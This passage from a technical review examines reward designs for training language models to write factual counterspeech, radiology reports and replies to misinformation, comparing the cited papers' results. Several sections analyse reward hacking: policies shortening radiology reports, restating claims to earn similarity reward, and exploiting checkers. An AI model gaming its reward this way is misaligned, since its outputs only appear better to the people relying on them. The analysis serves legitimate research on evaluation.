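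The average also doesn't show how much of a reply lacks support. The reward is 0.41 if two of the five passages support each triplet, but it is also 0.41 if all five support 40% of the triplets and none support the rest. The factuality scores that Wang and colleagues report for F2RL all lie between 0.40 and 0.43, so they could come from either kind of reply.

Adding passages lowers the score too. If one of k passages supports the triplet, the score is 0.05 + 0.90/k, which gives 0.95 for one passage, 0.50 for two, 0.23 for five and 0.14 for ten. Wang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 10 with Llama3 and found that the factuality score tended to fall. They attribute this to the model making more errors when it has too much evidence. That may be true, but the score could fall the same way even if the model's reply never changed, so this test can't separate the two explanations. Nor can the drop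 they saw in average similarity to the evidence.

Older work on summaries gives direct evidence that averaging all the scores is the weaker choice. *SummaC* (2021) introduced a method that scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those. In its worked example, with four source sentences and three summary sentences, the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Averaging all twelve scores, as F2RL would, gives 0.21. On six datasets of labelled summaries, keeping the best scores gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 62.8% for averaging all scores.

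Keeping the best score makes a checker more likely to accept an unsupported triplet as the number of passages grows. If it wrongly accepts such a triplet 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 23% with five passages and 40% with ten. A version of *SummaC* that learned from the whole distribution of scores did somewhat better, at 74.4%.

### Three terms against one

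The factuality reward can't exceed 1, while the faithfulness sum can reach 3. With γ at 0.5, factuality makes up a quarter of the largest possible reward, and γ would have to be 0.75 for the two parts to have equal maximums. On one of the test sets, Llama3 after training averaged 0.40 for factuality and 2.17 for the three faithfulness terms together, so at γ = 0.5 factuality would make up a smaller share of its reward, about 16%.

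Training responds to differences between replies, though, so how much each term changes when a reply gets better or worse matters more. Averaging over passages also makes the change in the factuality reward smaller. Replacing one false statement in a six-triplet reply with a statement that a single passage supports raises that reward by 0.18/6, or 0.03. If the formula used only the best passage, the increase would be 0.15. At γ = 0.5, raising the stance score from 0.75 to 0.83 increases the overall reward more than two such replacements do.

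*Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024) also trains a counterspeech system with PPO, but its reward is the mean of stance, argument quality and toxicity scores, each rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Each aspect therefore has the same maximum, though not necessarily the same spread between replies.

### Similar texts can disagree

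Two of the three faithfulness terms measure similarity, and a text can be very similar to a passage while contradicting it. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) reports that for three models from the BGE family (though not BGE M3), the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.89 with a paraphrase and 0.94 to 0.96 with its negation. Among the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, though, the original was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time, on average across the models Cao tested.

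In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check that used embedding similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96, and the check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Altered quantities were among the hardest edits to catch. The study is small, and some other embedding models did much better. When paraphrases and reversals had the same word overlap with the original, the two best models, one of them a BGE model, ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

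Wrong details are probably a greater danger for F2RL than outright reversals, because the stance classifier should penalize a reply that ends up agreeing with the post. If a reply turned $3 billion into $30 billion, its similarity to the evidence would hardly change, and its stance score wouldn't change at all. Only the factuality term would penalize the error, by about 0.03 in a reply with six triplets.

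The similarity terms also encourage repetition. Restating the claim is the easiest way to resemble it, and should also raise similarity to the evidence passages, because BGE chose them for their resemblance to the claim.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained GLM4, Qwen1.5 and Llama3, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used an uncensored variant of Llama3 because Meta's chat version often refused to answer hateful posts. The posts came from three datasets. CONAN has 4,078 pairs of hateful posts and expert replies, MTCONAN has 5,000 pairs covering more target groups, and MTKGCONAN has 196 pairs with background knowledge attached. They used a quarter of the data for testing, which is only about 49 posts for MTKGCONAN.

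The closest comparison is a method they call CoTR, in which the untrained model writes a claim, retrieves evidence and then writes the reply. Each cell below gives the CoTR score and then the F2RL score:

| Dataset and model | Factuality | Opposition to the post | Similarity to claim | Similarity to evidence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN, GLM4 | 0.376 → 0.402 | 0.777 → 0.815 | 0.654 → 0.729 | 0.621 → 0.649 | 0.742 → 0.738 |
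| CONAN, Qwen1.5 | 0.352 → 0.413 | 0.793 → 0.814 | 0.617 → 0.712 | 0.604 → 0.618 | 0.779 → 0.770 |
| CONAN, Llama3 | 0.369 → 0.401 | 0.752 → 0.829 | 0.663 → 0.713 | 0.610 → 0.628 | 0.763 → 0.755 |
| MTCONAN, GLM4 | 0.381 → 0.421 | 0.799 → 0.817 | 0.642 → 0.711 | 0.569 → 0.643 | 0.740 → 0.753 |
| MTCONAN, Qwen1.5 | 0.363 → 0.431 | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.601 → 0.714 | 0.553 → 0.637 | 0.776 → 0.763 |
| MTCONAN, Llama3 | 0.377 → 0.416 | 0.756 → 0.822 | 0.655 → 0.717 | 0.567 → 0.621 | 0.765 → 0.770 |
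| MTKGCONAN, GLM4 | 0.383 → 0.431 | 0.819 → 0.812 | 0.657 → 0.731 | 0.601 → 0.629 | 0.796 → 0.785 |
| MTKGCONAN, Qwen1.5 | 0.388 → 0.401 | 0.819 → 0.821 | 0.617 → 0.706 | 0.588 → 0.631 | 0.811 → 0.784 |
| MTKGCONAN, Llama3 | 0.339 → 0.417 | 0.812 → 0.823 | 0.668 → 0.721 | 0.589 → 0.632 | 0.815 → 0.793 |

Thirty-five of the 36 scores for factuality and faithfulness rose. Wang and colleagues describe the factuality gain as 3% to 6%, but the gain over CoTR ranges from 1.3 to 7.8 points. Similarity to the claim rose the most and most consistently, by 5 to 11 points, as one would expect if restating the claim is the easiest way to earn reward.

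The factuality scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. When the models were given only the post and no evidence, their replies still scored 0.30 to 0.37. The paper doesn't specify which passages the checker used to score them.

F2RL differs from CoTR in several ways at once: the supervised tuning, the PPO, and apparently also the voting and the reranking. The table has no row for a model with supervised tuning alone, so the gains could come from imitating GPT-4o as much as from the reward. An ablation, in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward and retrained Llama3 on CONAN, gives a partial answer:

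| Reward | Factuality | Opposition to the post | Similarity to claim | Similarity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Without factuality | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Without any faithfulness term | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Without opposition | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Without similarity to claim | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Without similarity to evidence | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

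Removing a term lowers its own score by 0.03 to 0.08 and changes the others by at most 0.01. Wang and colleagues conclude that every term contributes, and the table supports them. It also suggests, though they don't say so, that the reward accounts for nearly all of the measured gain and the supervised tuning for very little. Without the factuality term, the factuality score is 0.37, the same as for CoTR. Without the faithfulness terms, the other three scores are 0.76, 0.67 and 0.60, compared with 0.75, 0.66 and 0.61 for CoTR. This evidence is indirect, because each of those models also trained on the remaining terms, which may have raised or lowered the score for the removed term. The paper also reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so a difference of 0.03 could be partly luck.

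The aspects barely compete in this table. Dropping all three faithfulness terms raises factuality by only 0.01, so the uneven weights did less harm than the formula might suggest. Dropping only the term for similarity to the evidence lowers the similarity score by 0.04 but leaves factuality unchanged, which shows that resembling the evidence and being entailed by it are separate in practice as well as in principle.

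### Testing on the training reward

Wang and colleagues used the four terms of the reward as the scores in the ablation, computing factuality from the formula for r_fact and the other three scores from the terms of r_faith. Higher scores on unseen posts show that PPO raised the reward and that the improvement carried over to new prompts, but not that the replies got better, because a policy that learned to exploit the checker or the similarity function would get the same scores.

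Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied this problem in machine translation. In one experiment, using COMET, a learned quality score, to choose among 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered two measures of overlap with a reference translation by about 3.5 and 4.3 points. Testing with a different but related score didn't solve the problem, because related scores can rise together whether or not the translations improve. They studied choosing outputs and filtering training data, not reinforcement learning, and they expect the distortion to be weaker when a score shapes the model's training than when it picks the outputs directly.

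A better test would measure qualities that the reward leaves out. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) did this for replies to health misinformation. They used GRPO to train on a weighted sum of readability and a simulated reader's preference, then also measured factual accuracy and politeness. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy averaged 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the untrained model with retrieval, and politeness rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

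### What the human raters found

The main independent check on F2RL is human ratings. Five annotators, all students in their twenties, rated 100 replies to CONAN posts on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very good), where 3 means "OK". They could use search engines to verify facts, so their factuality ratings don't depend on the retrieved passages.

| System | Factuality | Refutes the post | Fits the claim | Uses the evidence |
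|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, evidence from memory | 2.97 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 2.78 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieved evidence (CoTR) | 3.56 | 3.69 | 3.74 | 2.67 |
| Llama3, evidence from memory | 2.67 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 2.56 |
| Llama3, retrieved evidence (CoTR) | 3.34 | 3.54 | 3.35 | 2.76 |
| Llama3, F2RL | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.68 | 2.89 |

These ratings are the paper's best evidence that the training helped. F2RL beat Llama3 with CoTR on all four questions, by 0.13 to 0.33 points, and brought a small open model level with GPT-3.5. The annotators also ranked the five systems for factuality in the same order as the automatic score did on CONAN. Despite its faults, r_fact therefore seems to track real differences in factuality between whole systems, though these are easier to compare than two replies to the same post.

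F2RL's gains are modest. Having Llama3 use retrieved evidence instead of its memory raised its factuality rating by 0.67, and everything F2RL added to that raised it by another 0.27. If the 100 replies cover all five systems, each system has only about 20. The paper doesn't report margins of error or how often the annotators agreed.

No system reached 3 for its use of evidence, and one of the paper's sample replies suggests why. The post says that not all Muslims are terrorists but that all terrorists are Muslims. The F2RL reply first cites Jamaat ul-Fuqra, which it describes as an Islamic terrorist organization, though such an example doesn't counter the post's claim. It then cites better examples, the Oklahoma City bombing and the 2011 attacks in Norway. Llama3 made the same mistake before training, so the reward didn't cause it. But the reward does little to discourage it, because none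 of its terms measures whether a fact helps the argument. If a passage describes the group in those words, it entails the triplets, the reply resembles the evidence, and the reply as a whole still opposes the post.

### The loss of variety

Wang and colleagues measure each reply's diversity as 1 minus its similarity to the most similar other reply in the set. They report that Llama3's diversity fell slightly on all three datasets, but their table shows a small rise on MTCONAN, from 0.765 to 0.770. Across all three models, diversity fell in seven of the nine comparisons with CoTR, by at most 0.027.

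They suggest three causes. The trained models reuse certain sentence patterns, typically a denial, then "in fact" with a positive statement about the group, then "for example" with the evidence. All the evidence comes from a single source. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model to rely on the retrieved text, so it invents less.

The results for the other methods complicate this account. On CONAN, most of the loss in diversity came before any training. Llama3's diversity was 0.790 when it supplied evidence from memory, 0.763 with retrieved evidence and 0.755 after F2RL, and the other two models followed the same pattern. On MTKGCONAN, retrieval raised diversity and F2RL lowered it. The sentence patterns may also come from the replies that GPT-4o wrote for the supervised stage, but we can't tell without a model trained only on that stage. The diversity measure could also understate the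 problem, because it is based on near-duplicates and might still count replies as diverse when they share the same structure but mention different groups and facts.

Wang and colleagues defend trading diversity for accuracy. They argue that counterspeech of this kind exists to correct harmful statements, so its credibility depends on accurate information. Creative writing may engage readers more, but it also raises the risk of errors, which could make the reply less effective. This argument is hard to dispute for a single reply, but it is less convincing for a system that answers thousands of posts, where regular readers would soon recognize the formula. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, list diversity as a goal alongside truthfulness and persuasiveness, partly because predictable replies seem less genuine.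 It is also unclear whether accuracy requires giving up diversity, since both GLM4 and Llama3 improved in factuality and diversity on MTCONAN.

### Fluency and persuasion

Wang and colleagues say that accurate use of evidence makes a reply more persuasive, but they didn't measure persuasion or fluency. The KL penalty partly protects fluency, but training has no comparable safeguard for the replies' effect on readers. Wang and colleagues advise volunteers to review every reply before posting, since replies can still contain factual errors and offensive language.

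It was already possible at the time to reward a reply for its effect. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024) describes a reward that used classifiers to predict how the conversation would continue. A reply earned 2 points if the classifier predicted little incivility afterwards, 1 for a medium amount and 0 for a lot. A second version gave 2 points if the hateful user was likely to come back without hate, 1 if the user was likely to stay away, and 0 if more hate was likely. Both versions rely on predictions and could be hacked like any other reward, but they at least concern what happens after someone reads the reply.

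Later evaluations asked people separately whether replies were effective. Participants in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) answered this question in addition to rating each reply's relevance, factuality, cogency and correctness on a three-point scale. Cima and colleagues tested persuasiveness on people and found that some simple ways of adapting a reply to the conversation and the user helped, while several others made replies worse. They also describe another team's field experiment, in which replies tailored to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. F2RL tailors its replies to the post too, so its factual gains alone do not guarantee that posting the replies would do any good.

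Facts may also be the wrong response to many posts. Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, built a system called FIRE that first sorts a post into one of five types and searches for evidence only if the post contains misinformation, a stereotype or a conspiracy theory. FIRE uses language models without fine-tuning them, and human evaluators preferred its replies to those of the strongest competing systems. Of the 4,784 posts in the team's collection, 51% belong to the other two types: language that dehumanizes a group, and expressions of disgust or opinion that make no factual claim. FIRE replies to those posts without evidence, so a reward like r_fact would have no passages to check the replies against.

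## Radiology reports rewarded for matching entities and relations

Nearly every sentence in a chest X-ray report is a checkable statement, and the public collections pair each image with a radiologist's report. Rewards based on structured facts have been used longest in this field. By 2019, researchers were rewarding a generator for reports that implied the right diagnoses. The generator receives an image and usually writes the findings section, which Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, describe as a full account of what the image shows. The reward measures how well this text agrees with the radiologist's.

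### The RadGraph scheme

Word overlap is a poor measure of agreement between radiology reports, because "effusion" (a build-up of fluid, usually around the lungs) and "no effusion" share a word but state opposite facts. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme that records the difference. It classifies entities as anatomy or observations, and labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Its three relations link an entity to another that it modifies, an observation to the part of the body where it is located, and an observation to another that it suggests.

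Take the short report "Small opacity at the left base. No effusion." The opacity is a pale patch, here near the bottom of the left lung. The graph would be:

| Entity | Label | Relation to another entity |
|---|---|---|
| small | Observation, present | modifies "opacity" |
| opacity | Observation, present | located at "base" |
| left | Anatomy | modifies "base" |
| base | Anatomy | none |
| effusion | Observation, absent | none |

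RefChecker's triplets can use any relation, whereas RadGraph allows only these three and stores negation in the entity's label.

Radiologists annotated 500 reports from a Boston hospital, marking about 29 entities and 22 relations in each. Jain and colleagues trained a model to do the same and measured its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the correct items that the model found. The model scored 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on new reports from that hospital, and 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. The radiologist benchmark for relations was 0.95 in Boston and 0.75 at Stanford, so the model came close to human performance on relations only at Stanford, where the radiologists disagreed more with each other.

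The scheme has no special labels for change over time, which radiologists often describe. *RadGraph2* (2023) adds labels for changes such as a worsened condition or a new device, and supplies 800 annotated reports.

### Scoring the overlap

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned RadGraph into a reward. The extraction model builds one graph from the generated report and another from the radiologist's, and each graph becomes a set of items. If the sets contain g and r items, and m items appear in both, the reward is

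F1 = 2m / (g + r)

The reward has three variants, which differ in what an item contains:

- **Entities:** the entity and its label.
- **Linked entities:** the entity, its label, and whether any relation leads from it to another entity.
- **Full relations:** the entity, its label, the type of relation and the entity it leads to.

Here is how three faulty versions of the short report would score:

| Generated report | Entities | Linked entities | Full relations |
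|---|---|---|---|
| Small opacity at the left base. Effusion. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opacity at the left base. Small effusion. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Small opacity. Effusion at the left base. | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every word in these reports also appears in the reference, but the effusion never matches because its label has changed from absent to present. Only the full-relations variant detects that "small" now describes the wrong thing in the second report. If the reference were only "No effusion" and the generated report only "Effusion", all three variants would give 0.

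The first row also shows a weakness. Inventing an effusion lowers the reward by only 0.2, because the effusion is one item in five and the reward doesn't weight items by medical importance.

### What the first RadGraph rewards achieved

Delbrouck and colleagues first trained a small model, with 26 million parameters, to imitate about 152,000 findings sections from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection from which the RadGraph reports also came. They then applied reinforcement learning with self-critical sequence training, an older relative of GRPO. The policy samples a report, and the update raises that report's probability if its reward exceeds a baseline and lowers it otherwise.

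The table gives results on 2,347 test reports. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with the reference report. The disease score is an F1 that compares the labels a classifier called CheXbert assigns to the generated and reference reports for five conditions.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Diseases | Entities | Linked entities | Full relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 10.5 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
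| Entities | 11.4 | 26.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| Linked entities | 11.4 | 26.5 | 62.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| Full relations | 11.6 | 25.9 | 51.4 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 |

The factual scores rose a great deal, including the disease score, which wasn't part of the reward. The gains carried over to Open-i, a collection from Indiana the team used only for testing. The linked-entities reward raised the disease score there from 33.1 to 49.1.

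The most detailed reward was the weakest overall, though it did slightly better on its own measure. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect it is too strict. Only 20% of the relations generated under it were fully correct, and partly correct ones usually received no reward. Under the linked-entities reward, 39% of the relations counted as correct by its looser standard.

Word overlap rose slightly, but RadGraph was not the only reward used in training. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that rewarding entities alone would encourage ungrammatical strings of medical terms, so they gave the RadGraph reward a weight of 0.495, BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) 0.495, and imitation 0.01. They report no run with BERTScore alone, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from the RadGraph reward.

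The training also failed to teach the model to express doubt. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered 3% of the uncertain observations in the references, and afterwards it recovered none. About 30% of the words that the references marked as uncertain came out as definitely present or absent. This is a serious fault in a medical report. Sloan and colleagues cite a finding that 35% of radiology reports express uncertainty.

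### RadGraph inside composite scores

Recent systems use larger models and GRPO, and they usually combine RadGraph with other measures. The best-known combination is RadCliQ, which includes RadGraph F1, similarity of disease labels, BERTScore and BLEU, and is fitted to radiologists' judgments. Lower RadCliQ values are better.

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the negative of RadCliQ as the reward. They also tried several individual measures as the reward. In the table below, GREEN is a score from a language model that identifies matched findings and clinically significant errors. It was not used as a reward in any of these runs. GLEU is another measure of word overlap.

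| Reward | RadGraph F1 | Diseases | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 alone | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph alone shortened the reports by more than half and worsened most other scores, which Gundersen and colleagues call strong signs of reward hacking. It also raised RadGraph F1 less than the other rewards did. This may be partly because they trained on a "complete" version of the measure, apparently the full-relations variant, but tested on a more lenient one.

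F1 only weakly discourages very short reports, even though omissions lower recall. Adding an item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.2, the policy gains by leaving out anything with less than a 10% chance of an exact match. Rare findings are likely to fall below that threshold, and so are correct findings that radiologists could word in several ways.

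The GLEU result is perhaps the more surprising, because plain word overlap did almost as well as RadCliQ. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) found something similar in *REVA-PO*. When they rewarded only BLEU-4, RadGraph F1 still rose from 0.220 to 0.246, and a disease score rose from 0.474 to 0.506. A higher RadGraph score after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward needs structured facts. Once a model has learned to write like a radiologist, moving it closer to the reference on almost any measure seems to improve its scores on the others.

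A larger system from Microsoft is better evidence for combining measures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained UniRG-CXR on more than 560,000 studies in two steps. The reward in the first step combined three of RadCliQ's parts: RadGraph F1 (weight 0.377), BERTScore (0.370) and disease labels (0.253). The second step added 1/(errors + 1) with a weight of 0.5, where "errors" is a language model's count of clinical errors relative to the reference report.

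Liu and colleagues measured what each training choice contributed, using the inverse of RadCliQ so that higher is better. The score fell by 11.4% with one-step training on a single measure, by 4.9% with one-step training on the composite reward, and by 2.4% with both steps but no KL penalty. These tests somewhat favour the composite reward because the final measure is close to that reward. But UniRG-CXR's RaTEScore, which measures medical entities and wasn't part of the reward, also improved.

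Imitation is still useful alongside reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment on MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 was 0.236 after imitation alone, 0.198 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.267 after both. Liu and colleagues suggest that RadGraph is sensitive to exact wording, which imitation teaches more directly.

### The cost of training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation here. For the small 2022 model, one pass through the data took 7 to 10 hours, compared with 50 minutes for imitation. Gundersen and colleagues ran 32 copies of RadCliQ at once so that scoring would not slow down training.

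Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, tried training on less data. Their main reward is the F1 of CheXbert's disease labels, without RadGraph. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of reports that all earn the same reward, and 35.5% of their groups were like this. They therefore sampled ten reports for each image and favoured images whose predicted diseases varied most. With the selected 20% of the data, the share of uninformative groups fell to 16.9%, and the disease score was 0.516, the same as with the full set.

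A fifth of the data was enough for the most heavily rewarded quality, but other qualities suffered. RadGraph F1 was 0.231 with the selected data and 0.289 with all of it, and BLEU-4 was 0.097 instead of 0.125. The selection also requires generating ten reports for every image in the full training set, while training uses eight per image, so the savings must come from scoring fewer reports and making fewer updates.

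Lu and colleagues also modified GRPO, which normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. They gave more weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's diagnosis. On the full data, this raised the disease score from 0.507 to 0.516 and RadGraph F1 from 0.246 to 0.289.

Their tests show the harm to language quality more clearly than the 2022 results do. With the disease score as the only reward, BLEU-4 was 0.046, about half its value after imitation. Adding BLEU-2, a looser measure of word overlap, to the reward from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 but lowered the disease score from 0.514 to 0.510. Adding it only in a second phase raised BLEU-4 to 0.097 and the disease score to 0.516.

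### Matching a reference and checking evidence

A RadGraph reward also falls when the generator leaves something out, whereas a checker such as RefChecker checks only what a text contains. In the opacity example, omitting "No effusion" lowers the reward from 1 to 0.89 but would leave factual precision at 1.

However, the reward treats the radiologist's report as complete. If the generator correctly adds "Old rib fracture", which the radiologist didn't mention, the three added items match nothing and the reward drops to 0.77. The report with an invented effusion scored 0.80, so a false report can score higher than a true one that contains more than the reference. RefChecker would label the fracture undecided instead of contradicted, but factual precision would still count it as a failure. A checker that could read the image reliably would accept it.

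Radiologists also make mistakes, so a reward for matching their reference reports trains the policy to repeat any errors in them. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3% to 5% in radiology reports.

Omissions in a reference report are especially hard to interpret. If the report doesn't mention an effusion, the radiologist may have seen none or may not have thought it worth recording. RadGraph counts a generated "no effusion" as an error in that case, whereas the disease score that Guo and colleagues used treats "absent" and "not mentioned" as the same. Automatic checkers also differ in how they handle omissions. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a checklist that didn't mention a finding and a sentence that correctly denied it. The rate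 at which the models accepted the sentence ranged from 1% to 97%.

A good match also doesn't prove that the generator used the image. Liu and colleagues tested a baseline that copied the patient's previous report. On second examinations, copying had an inverse RadCliQ of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.36 for UniRG-CXR. From the fifth examination on, copying scored 0.90 and GPT-5 scored 0.92.

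Matching also needs a human-written reference for every training prompt. Hospitals produce these routinely, but few other fields do. No such reference is needed when the input is already a list of facts. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Triples-to-Text Generation with Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-augmented Structural Neural Networks*, rewarded a generator for the number of input triplets that an extractor could recover from its text. An automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.517 to 0.558 for inputs of one triplet, but there was no benefit for inputs of four, probably because the extractor missed more of the triplets.

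### What radiologists thought of the reports

Radiologists can judge a report against the image, which makes their ratings the best test of these rewards. Delbrouck and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare reports for up to 100 images. On average, both preferred the linked-entities model to an earlier model whose reward matched medical terms and penalized contradictions, but their preferences varied from image to image. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether radiologists prefer reports from reward-trained models to reports from models trained only by imitation.

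Liu and colleagues had four radiologists rate reports from four systems on a 1-to-5 scale and count the clinically significant errors. MedGemma and MedVersa are medical models from other teams.

| System | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | False findings per report | Omissions per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
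| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

UniRG-CXR came first on every measure, with its clearest lead in factual accuracy. The radiologists agreed with one another only moderately (an average correlation of 0.54). They also didn't rate a version of UniRG-CXR trained without reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed to these results.

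On two collections that Liu and colleagues kept out of training, GPT-5 ranked well below MedGemma and MedVersa by RadCliQ, but the radiologists, who rated a different collection, placed it above both overall. This is only weak evidence that matching undervalues reports that are useful but worded differently, because the collections differed and the radiologists put GPT-5 last for factual accuracy.

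Omissions remained three times as common as false findings in UniRG-CXR's reports, even though its reward penalized both.

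## Replies to misinformation rewarded for evidence, refutation and politeness

A radiology reward can compare each report with one that a radiologist wrote, but a false post on social media has no single correct reply. Instead, people can label replies as polite or rude and as supported or unsupported, and classifiers trained on those labels can provide the reward. He, Ahamad and Kumar used this approach for a system called MisinfoCorrect in *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (2023). Yue, Zeng and colleagues added a search of scientific articles in their system, RARG, described in *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024). *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) highlights only these two systems for correcting misinformation.

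### The five rewards of MisinfoCorrect

MisinfoCorrect generates replies to tweets that falsely claim Bill Gates created COVID-19 vaccines to depopulate the world, or that the vaccines contain microchips, cause infertility or alter DNA. He et al. cite earlier findings that ordinary users write 96% of the replies that counter misinformation, and that two thirds of such replies are rude and lack evidence. They wanted a tool to help these users write better replies.

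Of the 754 replies in the team's Twitter data that countered a false post, 288 were rude, only 51 were polite, and only 181 gave any evidence. The team therefore had 17 students write 591 more replies, with guidance to refute the post, give reasons and stay polite. One real reply to a tweet that called the vaccine gene therapy was "You are born to speak nothing but lies." A student answering the same tweet began "Sorry to see you think in this way", explained what the mRNA does, and asked the poster to stop.

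The reward is a weighted sum of five scores. The first three come from classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from Google:

| Aspect | How the score works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Classifier applied to the reply | 1 |
| Refutation | Classifier applied to the post and the reply | 1 |
| Evidence | Classifier applied to the post and the reply | 1 |
| Fluency | Inverse of the reply's perplexity | 10 |
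| Coherence | Similarity between the post and the reply | 0.1 |

The politeness classifier builds on earlier politeness research. The refutation classifier was first trained on an existing set of replies expressing belief or disbelief. He and colleagues then fine-tuned both classifiers on their own data. They trained the evidence classifier on 573 replies with evidence and 573 without. The evidence classifier had an F1 of 0.92, and the refutation classifier 0.80. The paper also reports 0.80 for the politeness classifier, but the precision and recall it lists are identical to the evidence classifier's and would give an F1 of 0.92, so there is probably a copying error.

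Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, in this case OpenAI's GPT-2. A perplexity of 10 means that GPT-2 was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The fluency score is then 0.1, and its weight of 10 raises it to 1, in line with the other scores. He and colleagues chose the weights by trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for each aspect. The fluency term discourages garbled text, which has a high perplexity, but a policy can also earn fluency reward by writing clichés, because they are easy to predict.

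The policy starts from DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, and first imitates the collected replies. Reinforcement learning then minimizes

−r · log π(y|x)

for each sampled reply y to a post x, where r is the total reward. This is much simpler than PPO, with no value model, no clipping and no KL penalty. Since r is almost always positive, every update makes the sampled reply more likely, and a poor reply loses ground only when better ones gain more. Without a KL penalty, the fluency score is the main protection against degenerate text.

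### What each reward added

He and colleagues trained versions with a single reward and compared them with a version that had only imitated the replies. Lower perplexity means more predictable text:

| Reward | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence | Perplexity | Relevance to post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 | 10.0 | 0.930 |
| Politeness | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 | 9.0 | 0.877 |
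| Refutation | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 | 9.1 | 0.856 |
| Evidence | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 | 8.9 | 0.913 |
| All five | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 | 8.0 | 0.960 |

Politeness and refutation trade off against each other. Rewarding either one alone lowered the other by 0.08 to 0.11 and the evidence score by about 0.07. The evidence reward did little harm to the other scores. The full reward ranked second on all three classifier scores, which is a reasonable compromise. In F2RL, the counterspeech system, there was almost no such trade-off between the aspects.

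Applying the weights to these averages gives a total reward of about 3.5 for the imitation-only model and 3.9 for the full system. Fluency accounts for about 60% of that increase and evidence for only 7%. Perplexity also fell in the three runs that didn't reward fluency, which may mean that training with each classifier made the replies more formulaic.

Better training examples improved the evidence score more than the reward did. Adding the students' replies to the training data raised the imitation-only model's score from 0.623 to 0.693, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.723.

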